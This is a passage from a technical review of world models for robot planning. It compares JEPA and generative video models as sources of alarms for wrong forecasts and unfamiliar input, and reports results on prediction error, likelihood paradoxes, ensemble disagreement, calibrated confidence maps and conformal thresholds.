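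On recorded actions, LeWorldModel was about equally accurate with and without the new codes, and the version with the codes was sometimes the worst. On the candidate actions considered by the planner, the ordinary model's error was several times larger than on the recordings, while the error of the model with the codes grew less. An auditor who tested both models only on held-out recordings would therefore have missed that the ordinary model was less accurate on the planner's candidates. Lower error on those candidates doesn't fully explain the better planning, since success on Push-T improved even at distances where the forecasts had not become more accurate.

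#### Checking a plan in physical units

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from LeWorldModel on Push-T. The planner found actions whose predicted distance to the goal was 4.40, lower than the 4.75 for an expert's actions. But the planner's largest action was 2.3 times as strong as the expert's, and its plan moved further from the expert's as the search went on.

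They added a decoder that turns the predicted representation into physical quantities such as positions. A plan now had to match the goal both in representation space and in the decoded quantities. They also replaced the random search with a gradient search that starts from a learned proposal. Together, these changes raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%.

Most of that gain came from the new search. In a comparison with 50 trials per task, the old planner succeeded in 77% of trials, the new search without the decoder in 91%, and the full method in 96.5%. The decoder also needs training frames with known physical states and a numerical description of the goal, and a robot outside a laboratory may not have these.

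#### A forecast of progress that never comes

In *CriticJEPA*, the planner's predictions grew more optimistic during a single search. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) followed JEPA planners through whole episodes of block pushing. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was while the model kept predicting progress. With the T-shaped block, the model predicted a gain of 0.030 from each step, which is more than the total distance left at the end of a typical successful episode (0.021).

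In most of these settings, the robot moved out and back without touching the block. The next frame therefore looked the same, and because the planner started each search from its previous plan, it produced almost the same plan again. The robot also stalled on familiar shapes and clean images, so unfamiliar input can't be the only cause.

This kind of wrong prediction is easy to detect once the next frame arrives, because the model predicted progress and the new representation shows none. Lee and colleagues' planner stores this error after each step and adds it to later predictions for similar states and actions, so a useless plan no longer looks good when it comes up again. Success with the T-shaped block rose from 53% to 69%, and to 79% when they also trained the model in advance on the planner's own attempts. With DINO-WM, however, the two changes together left success unchanged at 52%.

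The remedy also failed when the researchers coloured the block red, which the model had not seen in training. Success was 11% with or without the remedy, compared with 64% for the original planner on normal images. A linear probe could still find the red block's position, but its R² for the block's angle fell from 0.95 to 0.49. The unfamiliar colour had apparently caused the encoder to lose much of the information about the angle, which the task depends on. The stored errors compare one representation with another, so they can't restore an angle that is missing from both. Updating the model's weights during the episode didn't help either, with a success rate of 9%.

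## How well generative models expose their own errors

In the simulator experiments, some JEPA forecasts were wrong despite a low representation error. This counts against JEPAs only if generative models reveal their errors more reliably. In principle they should, because they assign probabilities to observations and produce frames that people can look at. But likelihood has been a poor way to detect unfamiliar images, and many current video models also forecast in a compressed representation.

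### House numbers that look more likely than dogs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that an obvious way to detect unfamiliar input, flagging any image with a low likelihood, can fail badly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The average loss, which is lower when the likelihood is higher, was 3.46 bits per pixel value on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the loss was about 3,300 bits lower on the average house number than on the average new CIFAR-10 image.

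The house numbers as a group had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images didn't cause this result. The same reversal appeared in two other types of generative model and with other pairs of collections. But it didn't happen in the other direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, CIFAR-10 images did not get the higher likelihood.

The problem has not gone away. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, put the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 model below 0.1, far worse than guessing. Their explanation rests on an exact formula for a model's average loss on a collection of images:

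average loss = entropy of the collection + mismatch between collection and model

Suppose frames with a folded curtain have an entropy of 10 bits and the model fits them perfectly, so its average loss on them is 10 bits. Frames of an unfamiliar glass ball in front of a plain wall have an entropy of 2 bits, and the model's mismatch adds 5, for an average loss of 7. The loss is lower on the ball frames, even though the model fits them worse, because their entropy is 8 bits lower.

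When Kim and Yoon added faint noise to the house numbers, which raised their entropy, the AUROC rose to nearly 1. That test required knowing in advance which images were unfamiliar. Their practical method uses a pretrained encoder to measure how closely each image resembles the training images, and adds more noise when the resemblance is weak. This method put the likelihoods in the expected order for ten pairs of collections. It worked about as well when the generative model received only the noise, without the image, so the encoder was detecting the unfamiliar images and the likelihood only reflected the amount of noise.

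### Density depends on the units

A better generative model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the rule for how a density changes when someone relabels the data without losing information:

new density = old density / stretch factor

JEPA-SCORE uses the same rule to calculate a density from an encoder's slopes. In the example of the ball on a one-metre track, the density was 1.8 per metre on the left half and 0.2 on the right. Measuring positions on the left in units twenty times smaller lowers the density there to 0.09, below the 0.2 on the right. The right half then looks more common, although the ball is there no more often than before. Another choice of units makes the density the same everywhere, so no position looks unusual.

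In one example, the data are single pixels. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the others are shades of black. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger, so both groups have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags one particular shade of dark grey but not the white pixels, which a person would pick out at once.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that pixel values are not natural units for an image, because they depend on the camera's sensor, the image processing and the chosen resolution. Learned representations have the same problem, even when they contain only relevant information. Even if the representations are required to follow a Gaussian, they prove that a relabelling can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point without changing the overall distribution.

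Dividing by a second density avoids the dependence on units, because any change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The second density describes abnormal inputs, so someone has to guess in advance what those look like. Using a single density also amounts to a guess, namely that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the chosen space. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that a single density gives the best possible AUROC if this assumption holds, but it may not hold in the space of pixel values.

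Researchers have tried many repairs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity, and typicality tests, which flag inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. They flag high values because the most likely outcome may never occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin had changed. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes the same problem for images. However, typicality tests also depend on the units, since every point is equally typical in units that make the density uniform.

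The reversal may be mainly a problem with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in tabular data. An auditor can still use likelihood to compare different models on the same images, where the units cancel out.

### Better alarms from representations

Likelihood has detected unfamiliar data better when researchers calculated it for representations instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and can then generate new examples from pure noise. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The same type of model separated the two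 datasets well when they trained it on an image classifier's representations.

A further test used larger encoders, with ImageNet photographs as the familiar data and four other collections as the unfamiliar data. The average AUROC was 0.93 with DINOv2 but only 0.64 with MAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. DINOv2 had far more training data, but DINO, an earlier version trained on the same ImageNet images as MAE, still reached 0.87. On one collection of nature photographs, the likelihood from MAE's representations had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. In this test, learning to reconstruct images therefore made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

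This supports the argument for predicting in representation space. DINO-WM uses DINOv2 as its encoder, so a developer could add such an alarm without changing the world model. The likelihood model may be unnecessary, since measuring the distance to nearby training representations did equally well with DINOv2 (0.93).

Detecting unfamiliar data still depends on what information the encoder keeps. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines several encoders because each is sensitive to different kinds of change. Similar datasets are also harder to tell apart. Järve and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.73 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data.

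### Video generators also predict representations

According to Ding and colleagues, generative adversarial networks don't provide a likelihood that anyone can calculate, while variational autoencoders and basic diffusion models provide only a lower bound on it. Other diffusion and flow models allow an accurate calculation, but it requires tracing each example back to noise through many small steps and adding up the changes in volume along the way.

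The leading video generators are diffusion or flow models that work on compressed frames, as Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*. A network called a tokenizer first learns to compress frames and rebuild them. A second network then learns to predict the compressed frames, and the tokenizer's decoder turns those predictions into images. A likelihood calculated from the second network applies to the compressed frames, in units that depend on the tokenizer.

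The contrast with JEPAs is therefore one of degree. The world model in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) compresses a frame of 150,528 numbers to 4,096, while LeWorldModel compresses it to 192. Both predict without producing pixels at each step of the calculation. The main remaining difference is how the encoder learns. Training penalizes a tokenizer when the decoder can't rebuild the frame, which discourages the tokenizer from dropping visible detail, while a JEPA's encoder has no such penalty.

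### Fluent video of things that didn't happen

Hansen and Wang studied how these models fail when the video still looks convincing. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games, with a record of every action. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, following the design of Dreamer 4, a recent member of the Dreamer family. They describe three kinds of failure:

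- In a *perceptual* failure, the tokenizer misrepresents the current frame before any forecasting begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In an *action-ignored* failure, the forecast hardly depends on the action. The video looks plausible, but the robot can't use it to choose between actions.
- In a *scene-diverging* failure, the forecast contains an impossible event, such as the ball in a game of Pong jumping back into play after a point.

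The maze example involves both discarded detail and unfamiliar input, and it shows that a reconstruction loss doesn't prevent either. But this failure is easy to check for by comparing the current camera frame with the tokenizer's reconstruction of it, without waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. This check isn't possible with a standard JEPA, because it doesn't produce a reconstruction.

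Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labelled failures and are available before the next frame arrives. The first decodes the predicted representation into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. The second measures how much the forecast changes during the last steps of noise removal. The third generates several forecasts from different random noise and measures how much they disagree. All three tend to rise when more of the scene is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion.

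Hansen and Wang tested the signals on about 9,000 new video sequences from the training tasks. They measured the quality of each rollout by how much closer it came to the real frames than a video that repeated the last frame. Each signal's rank correlation with this quality had an absolute value of about 0.80. The table gives the AUROC for two kinds of failure. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them raised the prediction error by less than 10%, and a scene as diverging if the rollout was no better than the repeated frame.

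| Signal | Action ignored | Scene diverging |
|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and encoding again | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Change during noise removal | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between forecasts | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Change during noise removal, not divided by motion | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The amount of motion alone identified diverging scenes almost as well as the best signal, possibly because a repeated frame is hard to beat when little moves. Without the division by motion, the change during noise removal predicted divergence less well than motion alone. Much of the signals' accuracy may therefore come from the correction for motion rather than from the model's own uncertainty. The AUROCs are also aggregated by task, so they show which tasks cause trouble more clearly than when a forecast goes wrong. Hansen and Wang give no AUROC for perceptual failures.

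Their results on the ten tasks withheld from training do show a clear response to unfamiliar input. The signal based on decoding and re-encoding averaged 3.9 on those tasks and 1.3 on ten of the training tasks. On the withheld tasks, the tokenizer's squared pixel error was roughly a hundred times larger, and the rollouts were much worse than repeating the last frame.

Retraining only the predictor on 50 recordings of random actions per new task barely helped. The rollouts beat the repeated frame only after Hansen and Wang also retrained the tokenizer. As with JEPAs, a better predictor couldn't make up for an encoder that had lost the relevant information.

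They also used the decoding signal to choose which actions to record, favouring those with the highest signal. Retraining on these recordings raised the average planning score on the new tasks from 0.28 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings of random actions gave 0.23, and recordings by experts or human players gave 0.36. With only three trials per task, the smaller differences are uncertain, but the signal seems to help find gaps in the training data. The experiments were all in simulation, so they don't show how the signals would respond to real camera noise.

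### Confidence for each part of the frame

A video generator produces one possible future at a time and doesn't normally indicate which parts of it are reliable. Mei and colleagues' C3 method adds this information. A small network uses the generator's internal features to estimate the probability that the error in each small piece of the compressed frame is below a chosen threshold.

They trained it with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. One is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the piece was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. If similar pieces are accurate 70% of the time, a stated probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of

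0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Outputting 1 would raise the average to 0.30, and outputting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25, so the network does best by outputting the true frequency.

On DROID, a large set of recordings from real robot arms, the model's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 7 percentage points on average. Mei and colleagues also tested a robot in a toy kitchen under conditions unlike the training data, changing the background, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper, and the average difference was 10 points. The result is encouraging for unfamiliar input, but it comes from only 50 recordings, and the mathematical guarantee of calibration applies only to data like the training data.

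Well-calibrated confidence estimates can still fail to locate errors. If 90% of all pieces are accurate, a network that assigns 90% confidence to every piece is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which pieces are wrong. The correlation between C3's confidence and the actual error was −0.15 on DROID. On Bridge, another set of robot recordings, it was −0.37 for the version with a single fixed threshold and −0.17 for the version that accepts any threshold. A simpler method, which generates several videos and measures how much they differ, did slightly better in one comparison (a correlation magnitude of 0.42 against 0.36) but takes more computation.

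C3 also decodes its estimates into a coloured map over the video. In one example, the robot tries to pick up a pot, and the generator adds a nonexistent green object to the robot's gripper. The object then changes shape and colour, and the map marks it in red. Such maps can direct an operator's attention to a small part of the frame, which a single error score for the whole frame can't do.

Mei and colleagues define accuracy by the error in the compressed frame, so C3 shares some limits with a JEPA's representation error. If the tokenizer drops a crack in the ball, a forecast without the crack counts as accurate. The risk is smaller than with a JEPA because the tokenizer is trained to rebuild frames. Error in the compressed frames also correlated with a standard measure of visible difference (0.73). The scoring rule doesn't require pixels, so a developer could train a similar network to estimate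 a JEPA's representation error, but would need a decoder to turn the result into a map that people can read.

### Forecasts that drift back to the familiar

*Dreamer* learns to reconstruct images, but it learns a policy from rollouts that stay in its latent state. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement reveals errors in those rollouts. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated tasks, each time with an ensemble of five predictors. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a cheetah, a hopper or a walker move.

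For each trained model, they chose ten familiar starting states, where the ensemble disagreed least, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it disagreed most. They ran 50-step rollouts and decoded the predicted body positions. They then took the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the real positions were from the predicted ones.

The disagreement was high at the start of the unfamiliar rollouts but quickly fell to the level of the familiar ones, while the error in the body positions kept growing. An operator who watched only the disagreement would have concluded that the forecast was becoming more reliable. Part of the fall could come from choosing the states with the highest disagreement, since lower values would tend to follow anyway. But disagreement also stayed low in the familiar rollouts while the physical error increased.

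Berger and colleagues attribute this to rollouts drifting towards familiar states. If the model starts with an unfamiliar glass ball, after a few steps the forecast may resemble a rubber ball rolling in the usual way. All five predictors were trained on many examples of that, so their predictions match, although the real ball is doing something else. Ensemble disagreement measures how familiar the predictors are with the state they are given, not whether the rollout should have reached that state.

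Plots of the rollouts support this explanation, but Berger and colleagues treat them as observations, not proof. For comparison, they examined a model that predicts a robot's physical state directly, without images or a learned representation. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so the failure was easy to notice. That model was trained on a different version of the cheetah task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a latent state.

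The rollouts also consistently predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, averaged over 1,000 random starting states per trained model. In these tasks, the familiar states seem to be mostly those of a robot performing well, so a rollout that drifts towards them also drifts towards high reward. A policy that learns from such rollouts may favour actions that work only in the model. When the model received a new observation before each prediction, its reward predictions were accurate, which suggests that frequent observation limits the overestimation.

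Training with a decoder doesn't keep errors visible when the rollouts stay in representation space. Dreamer's decoder could show the drift. When Berger and colleagues compared its decoded images with the simulator's, the two differed more as the rollouts continued. But the alarm used only the latent states. A check for implausible states, such as MEND, might also miss the later part of such a rollout, because by then the predicted states look normal.

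Berger and colleagues show that a generative model can have this failure. They suspect that it comes from how variational autoencoders learn a latent state. JEPAs learn theirs differently, and Berger and colleagues tested none, so their results can't establish whether JEPA rollouts drift in the same way.

### What a predicted frame still offers

Pixel error measures how far a forecast is from the camera's recording, on a scale that doesn't depend on the model. Hansen and Wang used it to compare their tokenizer with four others that compress frames to different sizes. Their tokenizer had the lowest error on tasks from its training data, but a far higher error than the other four on withheld tasks. They could not have made this comparison with representation errors, which have no common scale.

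A fixed scale can still give too little weight to what matters. Suppose a ball covers 400 of the 50,176 pixels in a frame, and its brightness differs from the table's by half the full range. If the forecast puts the ball where it doesn't overlap its true position, 800 pixels are wrong and the mean squared error is 0.004. An error of about 6% of the full range in every pixel's brightness gives the same result, even with the ball in the right place.

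An auditor who has both the forecast video and the recording can measure more than average pixel error. They can run the same ball tracker on both and measure the distance between the two positions in centimetres. If someone later worries about the robot's gripper, the auditor can measure its error from the stored videos too. With a JEPA, they would need the encoder and a newly trained probe.

People can also notice errors that nobody thought to measure. They can spot an object that appears from nowhere in a video without a recording of what really happened, but they need the real footage to tell that a ball has rolled smoothly to the wrong side of the post. Human inspection is slow. At 15 frames per second, Hansen and Wang's 427 hours of video contain 23 million frames, so people can look at only a small sample. When a planner compares hundreds of rollouts before each move, people have no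 time to look at any of them.

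## Tests of prediction error as an alarm on videos, robots and recorded operations

Most monitoring has to rely on an automatic score, such as the gap between a forecast and what then happened, measured in pixels or in representations. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, the gap in representations was the better alarm. But few of those tests changed only the space in which the model predicts, and some of the best results worsened sharply under harder conditions.

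### Surprise at impossible videos

Psychologists study what infants expect by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and timing how long they look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests V-JEPA with similar pairs of videos. In a typical pair, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out in only one. V-JEPA receives a few frames and predicts the representation of the next ones. The researchers measure the error in this prediction using absolute rather than squared differences, and call it "surprise". They average surprise over each video and count the model as correct if the impossible video has the higher average.

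V-JEPA was correct for 98% of video pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, a broader simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. These results fit LeCun's argument for dropping detail.

However, the two models also differ in their training data and training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting in representation space. Garrido and colleagues caution that other pixel predictors might do better. They also gave each model the number of input frames that worked best for it on each kind of event, so the percentages are each model's best results.

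On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error was clearly better than an untrained network's at detecting objects that vanished or jumped from place to place, but not clearly better at detecting objects that changed colour, passed through one another or stayed still when hit. An alarm based on it might therefore miss a ball that rolled straight through the post on the table.

An alarm on a working robot also has no matching normal video for comparison. In the IntPhys videos that test object permanence, surprise averaged 0.560 for possible videos and only about 0.008 higher for the matching impossible ones. The standard deviation among the possible videos alone was 0.016, twice that difference, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. If the scores follow bell curves, these figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 for videos judged one at a time.

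Using the highest surprise at any moment instead of the average raises that figure to about 0.86, because the peak depends less on how complicated the rest of the scene is. But ordinary events, such as a new object entering the picture, also cause peaks. Garrido and colleagues remove many of these peaks by making several forecasts from different numbers of input frames and keeping the smallest error. If one of the longer inputs shows the new object, the forecast made from that input can include it.

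### Photorealistic scenes and hidden objects

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,416 videos. It has photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Chance is also 50% on this test.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
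| V-JEPA | Learned representations | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representations | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Frames compressed by an autoencoder | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| People | | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The results for the main set are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they overstate how well the models perform. People also had a harder task than the models because they judged each video on its own.

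Cosmos complicates the comparison between JEPAs and generative models because it is a generative model that predicts compressed frames, which come from a network trained to reconstruct video. On the original IntPhys, it scored almost as well as V-JEPA 2 and far better than the pixel predictor. Much of V-JEPA's advantage there may come from predicting in a compressed space, whether or not the encoder learned that space as a JEPA. This is a conjecture, because the models also differ in size and training data.

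Bordes and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the low scores on their test. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. If its input no longer shows the ball that rolled behind the screen, it may predict a scene without the ball. The error would then rise if the ball reappeared, which is normal, but not if the ball had vanished, so a low error in such a scene is not evidence that the physics was normal.

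### A robot that reads gauges

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) tests several alarms on video from a robot that reads gauges in an office and at an industrial site. In a successful video, the robot gets a clear view of the gauge. In a known failure, something hides part of the gauge, the gauge is out of view or the camera is at a bad angle. The third class, anomalies, covers videos with conditions absent from the training data, such as glare, shadow and blur.

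The researchers trained one world model on successes and another on known failures. The system classifies a video as a success if its error is low under the success model and high under the failure model, as a known failure if the reverse is true, and as an anomaly if both errors are high. An error counts as high if it is above a threshold that 90% of a separate set of calibration videos stay below. For three of the signals, the table gives the percentage of videos in each class that were classified correctly.

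| Signal | Successes | Known failures | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation error | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Reconstruction error | 40 | 49 | 49 |
| Training loss | 80 | 89 | 85 |

In Ho and colleagues' experiment, representation error did about twice as well as reconstruction error as an alarm. Both errors came from the same generative system, which predicts in the compressed space of the Cosmos tokenizer. Ho and colleagues trained only the predictors and left the tokenizer's weights unchanged. The experiment shows that a generative system's representation error can be a good alarm. Because neither error came from a JEPA, it doesn't show that a JEPA has better alarms than a generative model.

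The comparison also doesn't cleanly test representations against pixels. Reconstruction error measures how well the system rebuilds an image, and Ho and colleagues attribute its weakness to training that made the tokenizer good at rebuilding even the failures. The training loss better shows what pixel errors can reveal, because it mostly measures the difference between the forecast frame and the real next one. It classified at least 80% of each class correctly. Much of the gap between 91% and 40% may therefore come from the difference between forecasting and rebuilding, although the training loss also includes some representation error.

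The results depend heavily on the thresholds. When Ho and colleagues raised them so that 95% of calibration videos stayed below, representation error classified 76% of successes and 77% of anomalies correctly. When they set the thresholds at the highest error among the calibration videos, it classified less than 10% of each class correctly, because a video must exceed at least one threshold to be assigned to any class, and hardly any did. They identified 90% as the best setting from results on the test videos, so accuracy on new recordings could be lower. The test set was also small, with 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 anomalies, all recorded within about a month.

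A different signal measured how far a representation was from the average calibration video, adjusted for how much the videos vary. It detected every anomaly at all three thresholds, but Ho and colleagues distrust it because it tended to overfit the calibration set. Its reported accuracy was also exactly 90% on both successes and known failures, which isn't a whole number of videos out of either 45 or 37.

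With the 95% threshold, representation error identified the outcome an average of about two to three and a half seconds before a human observer did. In a live demonstration on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because the robot had to send its data to a remote computer.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

A high prediction error shows that the prediction was poor, which can happen when nothing is wrong. In *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Jaiswal (2026) trained a small JEPA on 1,322 five-second recordings of city traffic, which contained the positions, speeds and headings of vehicles and pedestrians, not camera images. The JEPA predicted the representation of the second half of each recording from the first half, and Jaiswal ranked the recordings by the error in that prediction.

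The dataset labels 43.6% of the clips as complex, for example because of a turn across traffic or a pedestrian at a crossing. Among the 5% of clips with the highest error, 56% were complex when the trained network computed the error, and 65% when an untrained copy did. The top 5% contains only 66 clips, so the difference is six clips and could be chance. Over the whole ranking, the trained network's average precision (the share of flagged clips that are complex, averaged over alarm thresholds) was 0.512, compared with 0.489 for the untrained copy and 0.436 for guessing. Training accounts for less than a third of the improvement over guessing.

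The labels describe complicated traffic, not accidents or errors by the car, but ranking them by average prediction error still illustrates the difference between predictability and importance. Of the 58 types of situation, stopping at a traffic light with no car in front had the highest error, and being near several pedestrians had the second lowest.

Noisy measurements can also raise the error when the forecast is right. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) monitored a robotic crane during 240 runs by human operators. In 40 runs something hit the payload or its cable, and in 120 the researchers weakened one of the motors. Their world model forecasts physical quantities such as the angle of the boom and the swing of the load, so it is neither a JEPA nor a pixel predictor. Its errors have known units, but noise still affected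 them. When the researchers replaced precise motion tracking with ordinary cameras, the average precision of three methods that used only prediction error fell by 44% on average.

AWARE adds a second signal, an estimate of properties such as motor strength that it infers from the crane's recent movements. Using both signals, it reached an average precision of 0.93 with motion tracking and 0.77 with cameras alone, compared with 0.17 for a random signal. The estimate was better at detecting mildly weakened motors, while prediction error caught more of the collisions and severe motor faults. With cameras alone, the estimate also identified the weak motor in 88% of cases, which is more useful to a repair crew than a high error. A JEPA's encoder might filter out some of the camera noise before it affects the prediction error, but this experiment didn't test a JEPA.

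The choice of score can matter more than the encoder. In *GURU*, a paper by the company MSBAI, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA on normal operating data from small nuclear reactor designs, then added artificial disturbances to the temperatures, heat removal and power. Of four scores computed from the encoder, the distance to the nearest stored examples of normal operation best balanced detecting disturbances with avoiding false alarms, and it did better than representation error. Simpler detectors that used no world model also flagged many of the disturbances. The researchers describe the test as a sanity check.

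The result agrees with the tests on photographs in which distance to training examples was a good alarm for unfamiliar input. It doesn't hold everywhere, since rare cells in the gene-activity study were closer to the average than common ones. Distance to stored examples needs no forecast, so the alarm can respond as soon as the current data arrive. But, like JEPA-SCORE, this distance can't reveal a wrong forecast if the next frame is ordinary.

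### Flagging a plan before the robot moves

*Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids* (Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) reports the most direct test on a JEPA that plans. The researchers ran LeWorldModel on Push-T and TwoRoom and measured how well six families of signal separated failed attempts from successful ones. With goals 25 steps away, the planner succeeded in 88% of attempts on Push-T and 84% on TwoRoom. With goals 75 steps away, which they treat as out of distribution, it succeeded in 19% and 35%.

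One signal, a form of representation error, is the angle between the predicted representation and the encoder's representation of what then happened. Another makes the same comparison with slopes inside the predictor, which Walker and colleagues call centroids. These slopes describe how strongly a layer's summed output responds to each of its inputs. A third signal is the distance between the planned outcome and the goal, which the planner already computes. Two more families of signals compare the current state with the goal after translating both into a small set of learned features.

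The sixth family is a reconstruction-style baseline. The researchers build a dictionary of 64 typical patterns from 2,000 expert runs, use it to rebuild the current representation, and measure the part it fails to rebuild. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | Push-T, near goals | TwoRoom, near goals | Push-T, far goals | TwoRoom, far goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual representation | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
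| Predicted and actual slopes | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Planned outcome and goal | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Current state and goal, as learned features | 0.65–0.71 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Reconstruction-style baseline | 0.55–0.59 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.78–0.79 |

The baseline did worst in every setting. It measures how unusual the current internal state is, without using an image decoder or comparing a forecast with a camera frame, so its low score is evidence against this way of detecting unfamiliar input, not against pixel error. Its AUROC on near Push-T goals also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 0.2.

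The AUROC of 0.88 for plain representation error is compatible with the simulator experiments in which a low error accompanied a poor choice of action, because the two kinds of test measure different things. The simulator experiments compared many plans from the same start, most of which the robot would never carry out. Walker and colleagues compared whole attempts, using errors from actions the robot had taken. A prediction error can be a sign that an attempt is going badly without showing which other plan would have been better.

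They also used the slopes to build a gate that checks the planner's first plan before the first action. The gate measures how well the predictor's slopes align with the goal and flags the plan if the alignment is too weak. They set the threshold from attempts with near goals and needed no labelled failures. On those attempts, the gate raised no false alarms in Push-T and flagged 1% in TwoRoom.

On Push-T with far goals, the gate flagged 72 of 250 plans, and all 72 failed. These were only about a third of all the failures, so the gate missed most of them. On TwoRoom it flagged half of the plans and caught about three quarters of the failures, but 4% of the flagged plans would have succeeded. Walker and colleagues then gave the flagged attempts a closer goal, 50 steps away. Overall success rose from 19% to 26% on Push-T and from 35% to 48% on TwoRoom. Moving the same number of randomly chosen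 goals closer gave 23% and 38%, so the gate chose attempts better than random selection did. The gain still comes from completing easier tasks, and all the results come from one JEPA on two simulated tasks, with a different threshold and a different layer of the predictor for each.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator who uses any of these scores as an alarm needs reference data and a threshold. If the score is a prediction error, the operator must also wait for the outcome, which may be too late to stop the ball from rolling off the table. Walker and colleagues' gate and alarms based on ensemble disagreement avoid this wait, but they still need reference data.

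Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Suppose an operator records 99 normal rolls of a rubber ball and gives each roll a single score, such as its highest error. For a false-alarm rate of α with N recorded rolls, the rule is

threshold = the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. If the next normal roll comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds whatever the score measures and however its values are distributed.

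The number of recordings limits how low the guaranteed rate can go. With 99 rolls, it can't be lower than 1%, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 normal rolls. The guarantee also holds only if conditions stay the same. Ho and colleagues use the same kind of threshold but don't claim the guarantee, because lighting, operators and hardware may differ between calibration and use.

More importantly, the rule doesn't limit how many failures the alarm misses. If a glass ball produces the same scores as a rubber one, the alarm will almost never go off for the glass ball, even though the threshold is correct.

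Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, combined a conformal threshold with a safety filter. They used a generative world model and trained an ensemble to predict its next representation from the current one and the proposed action. Their score is

disagreement = uncertainty of the combined forecast − average uncertainty of the separate forecasts

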